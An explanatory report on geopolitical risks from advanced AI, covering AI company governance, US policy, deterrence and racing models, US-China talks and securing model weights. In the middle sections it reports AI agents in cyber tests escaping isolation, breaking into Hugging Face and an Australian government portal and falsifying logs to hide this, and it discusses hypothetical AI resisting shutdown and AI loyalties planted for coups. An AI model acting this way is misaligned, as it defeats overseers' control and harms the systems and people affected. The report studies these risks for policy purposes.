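# Geopolitical risk from transformative AI and national-security expertise in the governance of AI companies

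## What do transformative AI, geopolitical risk and national-security expertise mean here?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that elects a majority of the board of the AI company Anthropic. In June 2025 it announced a new trustee, Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute that works on defence and foreign policy. According to CNAS's profile *Richard Fontaine*, he advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy, worked at the State Department and the National Security Council (the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy), and held staff posts on the Senate's Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees. From 2021 to 2025 he sat on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense.

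Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained the choice by citing "the growing intersection between AI capabilities and geopolitical risks". In the same announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wants democratic countries to keep the lead in AI and expects the Trust to guide decisions that will affect the global balance of power.

Other developers have made similar appointments. Former generals, intelligence officials, diplomats and foreign-policy scholars now work for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, or sit on their boards, trusts and advisory councils. How much they can do depends on what they know and what position they hold, and the term "national-security expert" covers a wide range of both.

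### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy, security and society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The definition depends on the size of those effects, not on whether the system thinks like a person, so a system that passed every exam without changing how people work or fight would not qualify. Companies use the term loosely. Anthropic, for example, used it several times in its 2023 account of the Trust without defining it. The comparison with the industrial revolution is relevant to foreign policy because industrialisation changed which states could dominate others as well as how people earned a living.

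A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2026 these companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though the group can change with each generation of models. A company that only runs or resells another company's model is not a frontier developer. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise distinguishes developers from "inference providers", which host and run models, and "deployers", which offer them to end users.

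Training a model means adjusting an enormous quantity of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs are good enough. Anyone who steals a copy of the finished weights can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's data, researchers or training budget. The developer cannot monitor how the thief uses the model or take the copy back.

Geopolitical risk is the chance of harm from rivalry, coercion or conflict between states, or from shifts in power among them. It includes a state stealing a model's weights to speed up its cyber-attacks on a rival, but not a fraudster using a chatbot to write fake bank emails, which is a matter for the police. An incident can also become geopolitical after it happens. For example, an accident in a company's research can turn into a diplomatic problem if it affects another country's systems.

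### Why governments treat frontier models as a security matter

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who volunteer give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order creates no power to require a licence.

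*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, compares this treatment with that of dual-use goods such as sensors and lasers, which have both civilian and military applications. It also identifies a gap, since a major developer can decline. But the government has not relied on voluntary cooperation alone. The paper mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

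Outsiders can check very little of this. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A developer has to ask the NSA, an intelligence agency, whether its next model crosses the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

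On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The officials wrote "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, and did not name the systems concerned (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a possible weakness in lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin wrote in *Feds* (2026) that it was unclear whether the agencies meant that research.

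There is little evidence of present danger. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", the NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged, and the experts cited by Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* knew of no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The episode is still informative because a private company held the knowledge and chose which government would hear it first. Anthropic showed its results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. Philip Reiner, head of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, concluded in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that AI companies should now protect their models as national security assets.

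### Four kinds of expertise

National-security expertise is knowledge that people gain in military, intelligence, diplomatic, cyber-defence or related government work. The term covers people as different as a submarine captain and a treaty lawyer, neither of whom could do the other's job.

People learn from military and cyber operations how attack and defence work in practice, including how an intruder moves between machines, how long repairs take, and how a tired crew handles equipment that half works. At an AI company, this knowledge probably matters most when managers decide the order in which different groups get access to a model. Suppose a new model finds software flaws faster than any human team. OpenAI argues in its policy paper for giving such tools to defenders before offensive capabilities spread, and describes the present as a "defender's window" that may not stay open. Someone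 then has to decide who counts as a defender and how many weeks' head start a rural hospital needs before a general release, knowing that access can leak from every early recipient. Someone who has defended or broken into a military network has some basis for those judgements.

The same person would have views on how the company tests such models. OpenAI concedes that during its cyber evaluations, run with reduced safeguards, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

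Intelligence officers learn to judge who is doing something, and why, from evidence that is incomplete and that an opponent may have planted. AI companies face this problem when they examine their own usage logs. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that China-based AI companies were running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against American ones. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the copyist acquires some of its abilities without access to its weights. To the company being copied, such a campaign might look like a few thousand ordinary customers who ask a lot of questions. Managers have to decide whether to close the accounts immediately or keep watching them to find out who is behind them, and then whether to accuse a foreign firm in public. Intelligence analysts are used to stating how confident they are and what would change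 their minds, which helps because a false accusation is hard to withdraw.

Diplomats learn how other governments interpret an act, a delay or a silence. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself) got into an Australian government portal for health-care statistics and reached non-public files. OpenAI did not notify the Australian authorities until September, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Government investigators found no compromise of patients' confidential data, but UA.News still counts the breach among the reasons Foreign Minister Penny Wong gave AI a prominent place in the revised foreign policy she presented in November. A former ambassador could advise on how soon to tell a foreign government about such a breach,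 and through whom.

Arms-control experts bring a narrower skill, which is drafting limits that rivals can verify. OpenAI wants governments to encourage international collaboration so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. People who have negotiated weapons inspections would ask how one side could know that the other had slowed its AI development.

Specialists in defence procurement and law know how a government buys things, what it can demand of a supplier, and what it can do to one that refuses. A new weapon must pass procurement standards, safety reviews and independent tests before it reaches the field. AI has no equivalent rules, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes much stricter federal control. The paper puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on bringing in commercial AI at nearly $200 million. Without general rules, much depends on the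 contract. The company has to decide which military uses of its model to forbid in the contract, and whether to give up the sale over them. A dispute with the government can also harm the company beyond the lost sale. In August 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) described Anthropic as facing a Pentagon blacklist and fights over export controls.

Almost no one has all of this expertise. Fontaine's record fits diplomacy best, though he also did some work on defence legislation at the Armed Services Committee. CNAS lists no post for him in a military command or an intelligence agency. This is not an argument against appointing him, but the "extensive national security experience" that Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, welcomed is too broad a description to show whether Fontaine can judge a computer network's defences.

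### Who decides in a company

Any of these kinds of knowledge changes what a company does only if the person who has it can influence decisions, which depends largely on their formal position. Anthropic's 2023 account describes the usual American arrangement. Shareholders own the company, elect the directors, and can remove them or sue them for breach of their duties. The directors together form the board, which appoints the chief executive and oversees the senior executives, who hire everyone else and run the business day to day. Companies often pay directors partly in shares, which gives them a further reason to care about the share price.

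Boards commonly leave detailed work to small committees of directors, each of which studies one subject, such as the accounts, executive pay or safety, and prepares a decision for the full board. An advisory council, by contrast, gives the company its opinion but has no vote, and the executives may follow its advice, ignore it or never ask for it.

Suppose the head of security wants to postpone a release by two months because the model's weights are not yet safe from a foreign intelligence service. The chief executive can approve the delay immediately. If she refuses, a director who hears of it can take the matter to the safety committee, and the board can overrule her or even replace her. A retired general on the advisory council can tell her that she is making a mistake, but if she still refuses, he can do little more than resign.

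In an ordinary company, shareholders ultimately control all of these levers, and Anthropic argued that this pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. People outside the company who are harmed by its conduct have none of these levers. Economists call such harms externalities. Anthropic's examples include factory pollution and the national-security risks that weapons manufacturers create, and it expected AI to produce larger externalities than any before.

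A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic is one, with the stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors therefore have legal room to hold back a profitable model in the public interest. But the structure doesn't give outsiders the power to make them do so, because the rights to elect, remove and sue directors stay with shareholders. CBS News reports that Anthropic recently went public, so its shareholders now include stock-market investors.

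A trust can fill some of that gap. Trustees hold property for a set purpose or for other people's benefit, and may not treat it as their own. Anthropic's Trust holds a special class of shares that carries votes for directors but has no economic value. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they lack a shareholder's financial motive. Anthropic expected them to focus on extreme events and leave ordinary business alone. One of its examples was making sure that managers have reason to give future models "nation-state level security", meaning protection that could hold off a foreign state, despite the temptation to be first to market. The company called the arrangement an experiment and was not yet ready to recommend it to others.

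Fontaine was still a trustee in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. He is also a member of Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. He can give advice as a council member, and as a trustee he also helps choose the directors who vote.

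## Which geopolitical risks from advanced AI do analysts identify?

In March 2025 Jim Mitre, who directs work on global and emerging risks at the research organisation RAND, presented a US Senate subcommittee with five risks from advanced AI that he had identified with his colleague Joel Predd (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 percent of humans. Such a system could suddenly produce a decisive weapon, shift the balance of power between states, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, or act on its own in ways nobody controls. The pursuit of it could also make the world less stable before it exists.

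Mitre's five problems concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level or superhuman ability across a wide variety of mental tasks. In a later talk, he stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a company that keeps a dangerous model secret from terrorists also leaves a rival government unsure what the model can do.

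### Decisive weapons

Mitre's example of a "wonder weapon" is a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it disables an enemy's networks before the enemy can hit back. One country's developers would have to develop such a model first, and their government would have to turn it to military use and act, or threaten to, before others caught up. Mitre expects even the prospect of such an advantage to speed up the race.

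AI systems find important flaws, as the break-in at Hugging Face and the disclosures about cryptography showed in 2026. Disabling a state's ability to retaliate is a far larger task. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely ever to do this to a country with nuclear weapons.

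Fearon argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even an army with vastly better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed state. The attacker would have to destroy all the defender's weapons in one strike or stop every one that survived. A disarming strike needs an enormous number of things to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand. The defender can make it harder by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, deploying decoys, or making random choices that machines can't predict without information they lack. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since a desperate state could smuggle bombs across the border or release them from underwater drones near a port. He points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

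Fearon's argument rests on physics and organisation, and he acknowledges its limits. If AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, he isn't sure what anyone could do. He also accepts that a state which could find every intrusion in its own networks while blinding the enemy's might gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a while. A country with no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf can take little reassurance from his reasoning.

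### Shifts in power between states and inside them

AI could also change the balance of power gradually. Citing work by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Mitre told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a technology well is more important than inventing it. AI might make it harder for forces to hide, or change whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and the armed forces that reorganised fastest would gain the most.

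Fearon sees some of this already, in the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, although Chinese missiles already seriously threaten those forces. But he doubts that such gains would give any country global dominance. Even a brilliantly designed drone swarm requires factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests. On balance he guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. Even a country with the world's best arms industry would have little power to coerce a nuclear-armed North Korea.

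If adoption counts for more than invention, a lead of a few months matters less than the word "race" implies. The RAND researcher Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States develop advanced AI first, expecting China to make better use of it. But US officials talk as if the lead is vital. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

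AI could also change who holds power within a state. Fearon cites a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups*, on how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and enough of them can stop a coup by refusing. If AI systems did their work and obeyed one person, that check would disappear. The systems' loyalty to that person could be hard to detect, and in the worst case the same person would also command armies of robots and drones.

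Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people who might attempt this, along with heads of state and military officials. The risk therefore depends partly on how AI companies are governed. Anyone who can change how a model is trained without someone else checking the result could plant such a loyalty. The full scenario assumes that AI has already replaced much of an army and a civil service. If Fearon is right about how slowly large organisations change, that would take years, and many people would have a chance to object along the way. An early version in one ministry or security service would require AI to replace far fewer people.

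Fear of a foreign rival can make this danger worse, because it can be used to justify giving a few people control of the most powerful systems and keeping the details secret. Fearon writes that if AI really conferred god-like powers, it would make little sense to race for them, since no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

Most countries train no frontier models and depend on other countries for models and chips, so export controls aimed at another country can affect them too. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres, and it exempts companies with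 headquarters in the United States. A Malaysian data-centre company may now need a US licence for equipment that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one.

Dependence on a foreign AI model can harm a state faster than dependence on foreign chips, because chips keep working after delivery, while a developer can cut off access to a hosted model within a day. The US government has already made Anthropic suspend one. A state can reduce this risk by running models with published weights, which nobody can switch off from abroad, but it still needs a supply of chips.

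The main conclusion of *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, from slow change to AGI or something beyond it within five years. A government that controls neither the models nor the chips has fewer ways to prepare, but it can at least decide in advance which public services must keep running if a supplier, or the supplier's government, cuts off access.

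### Weapons knowledge in more hands

Mitre warns that AI could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to a non-expert, step by step, how to make a dangerous weapon such as virulent malware. He concedes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, but says AI agents may begin to carry out some of the steps too.

Fearon worries most that AI could give individuals and small groups the means to do great harm. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, some people would try. Governments are somewhat less likely to do so, because they fear retaliation and would struggle to protect their own populations from the disease. He puts propaganda in the same category, because small groups could use AI to run better influence campaigns and leave societies too distrustful to act together. He adds that social media has already done much of this without much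 help from AI.

Such an attack becomes a dispute between states when the group has unclear ties to a government and the victim must decide whether that government was behind it.

The main reason for doubt is that written instructions don't solve the practical difficulties of making a biological or chemical agent in quantity and delivering it, and doing that work is easier to detect than reading about it. Specialists remain divided on whether anyone can design an effective pandemic pathogen, according to a 2025 review by Nicole Wheeler that Fearon quotes.

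Rivals have a reason to cooperate on AI-assisted biology. The United States and the Soviet Union both came to want fewer nuclear-armed states, and Fearon thinks Washington and Beijing could reach a similar view about this technology. But inspectors would have a harder job than with nuclear weapons, because the same research also produces medicines and governments want many scientists to do it.

### AI systems that act on their own

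An AI system might also escape its operators' control. Mitre describes an AI system skilled at programming that breaks out of its test environment and acts across the internet in ways its designers never intended. In the extreme case, it resists being turned off because that would stop it from reaching its goal.

Reuters reported, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts, that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face break-in and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. The test had reduced safeguards, but the episode is still good evidence that agents can escape containment and conceal their actions. It is much weaker evidence that an agent could survive for long as an independent power. Mueller thinks AI is unlikely to take control of large military forces and start a war by itself in the near term, and that this outcome is avoidable.

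A misunderstanding between governments could come sooner. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power grid while pursuing some harmless goal. The grid's operators would see an intrusion from the United States. Washington could explain that nobody ordered it, but an attacker would say the same. The researcher Christopher LaRoche made this point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026, writing that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

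Mueller cautions against overstating this risk because he sees strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. After an agent's blunder, a leader would still have to decide that force was the right response.

### Why racing can raise the danger

The pursuit of AGI may be destabilising whether or not anyone achieves it. Mitre told the senators that governments act on what they believe a rival can do and intends to do, so a false belief could lead them to build up arms or strike first.

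Analysts disagree about whether a faster AI race increases the risk. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the collection, fears a long period before AGI in which nobody can tell how far a rival has got. A faster and more open race would shorten that period and give everyone similar expectations. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the problem because competition drives companies to neglect safety and security, which he says is already happening. He also forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work that people do on computers, which would make neglecting precautions more harmful.

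*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to examine the logic of Brundage's worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

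A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

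s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. With less enmity, a team loses less if its rival succeeds, so it has less reason to risk disaster to prevent that.

The more surprising result is that knowing about capabilities can make teams less careful. If every team can see every other's capability, the leader is careful when it is far ahead of the runner-up, but in a close race it gives up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams stay careful and weak ones take more risks. A team that knows no team's capability, including its own, can't react to a close race or to its own weakness, so it keeps more of its precautions. The table applies the model's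 formulas with μ = 2, which makes capability fairly important compared with risk-taking.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The pattern has exceptions. When enmity and μ are low, open information can be safer than private information, and extra teams sometimes reduce the risk if each knows only its own strength. The percentages mean little because nobody knows how to measure μ or enmity for real companies or countries.

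Kreps wants more openness because she fears a war that begins with a misjudgement. The model, which seems to contradict her, describes a different disaster, an accident caused by haste. A report that a rival is a few weeks behind could both calm a general and lead an engineering manager to skip a test. Governments are less likely to encourage such haste by sharing details about how to test an AI model safely than by sharing details about how good it is.

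Armstrong and colleagues also point out that teams which trust each other could agree to be safer than they would be under competition alone. Their model omits such agreements and assumes one finish line and one winner. If adoption matters as much as Mitre and Horowitz think, finishing second is less damaging and the pressure to cut corners should ease. The model also leaves out the possibility that the losing team attacks the leader, as a state could.

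### When would a state attack a rival's AI project?

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. It could be a missile strike on a data centre, a cyber-attack, sabotage or the assassination of researchers. Mueller identifies two steps that lead to such an attack. The AI race must give a government a motive to use force, and deterrence must then fail, so that its leaders decide the attack is worth the likely consequences. He thinks there is too much debate about the motive and too little about the decision.

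A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a state might make that decision. Suppose it attacks if p × q × V exceeds C, where p is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain a decisive advantage, q is the chance that an attack would prevent this, V is the loss the attacker would avoid and C is the loss it would suffer by attacking. If p = 0.3, V = 100 and C = 10, the state attacks when q is above 1/3. For example, p × q × V is 15 when q = 0.5, so the state attacks, but only 6 when q = 0.2, so it does not.

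Mueller's ways to avert an attack fit this formula well. A state can harden its data centres, hide them or build spares, which lowers q. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises C, although the threat deters less when the attacker expects to stay anonymous. It can also reassure the rival by sharing technology or being more open about its activities, which makes p or V look smaller.

All of these numbers reflect what a few leaders believe. If intelligence officers wrongly convince a president that p is 0.6, then even the weak attack with q = 0.2 has an expected benefit of 12, which is more than its cost. An exaggerated estimate of how close a rival has come could therefore help start a war that a sober estimate might have prevented.

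The formula compares an attack only with doing nothing, though a government could also spy, negotiate or try to catch up. It treats prevention as permanent, but a bombed project might return in two years with an angrier government behind it. It leaves out how the rival might respond to the danger, such as by hiding its work or striking first. The biggest omission is the risk of escalation, which a single figure for C hides. If a nuclear war counts as a loss of 10,000 on the same scale, a 1 percent chance of one would add 100 to C, and no values of p and q could then justify the attack.

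That is roughly why many analysts who study these scenarios don't expect them. Mueller, Mitre and two co-authors titled a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". Mitre also formulated the best-known problems on this list, but he thinks the worst outcome is improbable. Mueller adds that China might see no point in attacking American projects, because if it plans to follow quickly, it would do better to steal the results. Its leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

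Fearon agrees that a planned first strike is unlikely. He worries more about an intense crisis with some other cause, in which each side fears that the other is about to move. Brundage is more pessimistic. He thinks current policies will probably lead to an international crisis or something worse, and he warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes its nuclear deterrent is about to become useless. They disagree largely about whether leaders would recognise that such fears are exaggerated. Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, his analysis might not reassure a government that hasn't accepted it.

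### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the temptation to attack could lead to restraint. They call this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, and major powers can already carry it out, mainly through cyber-attacks. They also have a reason to do so, because a rival with vastly superior AI could dominate them, or lose control of its system and harm everyone. A government that knows this will expect others to disrupt any project that alarms them enough, so neither it nor its rivals have much to gain from racing for supremacy.

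The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because under MAIM a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, and so must detect it in time. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, when both sides will know about it. Mueller expects outsiders to find it hard to track progress towards AGI precisely. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not a better training method, and a government that relies on guesses may sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

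A government that threatens force to stop a rival's AI development also has to know how much progress is too much. Frontier developers release stronger models every few months, and no agreed line separates a better commercial product from a bid for domination. Brundage accepts in his essay that, in extreme cases, a coalition might threaten force against a state that breaks well-defined safety and security standards. But he says a preemptive strike becomes likely partly because no such standards exist. Without them, the target would not know which step would bring on an attack, and each government could draw the line based on its own fears.

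*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concentrates on escalation. A state that sabotages another's most valuable technology may provoke a military response. The danger grows if companies become good at protecting their projects from hackers and saboteurs, because ballistic missiles would then be the only remaining threat to those projects. Better security discourages an attack in Mueller's scheme, because the attack is more likely to fail, but it may also leave a frightened government to choose between accepting defeat and bombing a data centre.

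Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that they are describing a situation that may soon exist whether or not anyone likes it, as Cold War strategists did when they analysed mutual destruction. They say they do not advocate attacks on anyone's facilities. They contrast their proposal with calls to seize a monopoly on superintelligence, or to destroy the world's AI chips before anyone loses control. They claim that MAIM, "if carefully maintained", can both discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation.

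A lot depends on careful maintenance, which would mean that rivals can verify one another's claims, know roughly where the limits lie and have someone to call when a system fails for no obvious reason. Much of the arms-control experience described earlier would help with this. Critics don't dismiss deterrence altogether. *Against racing to AGI* counts it among the promising strategies because it would slow both sides, whereas each side in a race tries to slow only the other. The paper says it is implausible that deterrence could halt AI for good.

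### The US–China dialogue

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed only to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials considered this prudent and also useful to the United States, because talks can reveal China's progress and weak points. Chinese negotiators presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

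Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that their statements match closely, except that the Chinese State Council called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

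The leaders also differed in tone. Before the summit, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added that China took the same position. Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

An incident channel would address LaRoche's problem by letting each government ask the other about a strange intrusion before responding. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably prompt a call. But governments can only report incidents they know about, so both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. OpenAI said nothing to Australia for months, which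 suggests that companies will not report incidents voluntarily.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said that anything touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The basic terms were still vague in November. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether a stolen model or an AI-driven market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the line.

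Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that AI should not be autonomous in such operations. The Chinese account is more general. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The coverage mentions no inspections or penalties, and a human who approves whatever a machine recommends would satisfy Bessent's wording.

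The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo, of Fudan University, told the paper that officials on both sides should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, blamed new friction on American measures, including the chip rule Washington announced three days before the meeting. In Beijing's view, the United States is asking for cooperation on safety while trying to hold China back. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that there was no major breakthrough in Shenzhen and that China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures against the rule.

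American analysts don't expect much more from US-China talks for now. Chan thought Trump's confidence in the US lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. In his view, China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the US lead.

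## How do rival states reach an AI company's models?

If China plans to follow the United States closely in AI, as Mueller suggested, it gains more by copying American models than by attacking the people who build them. A foreign state could steal a model's weights, recruit or pressure someone inside the company, or train its own model on the American model's answers. It could also use the public product to spy on others without taking the company's secrets. A defence against one method may not work against another. Securing the weights, for example, doesn't stop a customer from asking the model millions of questions and training another model on the answers.

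### Stealing the weights

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels (SLs) that specialists still use to discuss this problem. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a company's defences could probably stop. A summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack a developer. The researchers estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

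| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who take an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hackers, in a routine operation |
| SL5 | The most capable state hackers, when the company is a top-priority target |

SL4 and SL5 concern the same attackers, but SL5 covers their most intensive operations. An intelligence service gives most of its many targets limited time, but it might spend years and a great deal of money on the few it wants most. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for data centres, describes SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" such operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, so even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection. A company can't easily test itself against methods that only a few agencies have seen.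 A former intelligence officer may know some of these methods, but usually isn't free to describe them.

Much of the defence is keeping few copies of the weights in few places. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines, including laptops. The speaker expected developers to increasingly confine weights to data centres. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some outside software with its own.

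The FAR.AI speaker said that nobody states publicly which security level the companies have reached, and offered only a personal estimate. Indirect evidence suggests none has reached SL5. Nevo has since proposed a national "sprint" towards it in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and a sprint would make little sense if the leading developers were already there. The draft SL5 standard is also only a first revision, so an auditor would have had no settled requirements to check them against.

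Anthropic told investors that it had held back the main training of a new base model for more than a month to improve protection against theft of its weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that training of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He added that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that other companies were finding flaws on a similar scale with AI's help. The delay is stronger evidence that Anthropic was dissatisfied with its security than the number of issues, which may include thousands of trivial faults. A company satisfied with its security would have had less reason to lose time in a close race. Amodei said that no incident, or credible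 concern about one, had prompted the decision.

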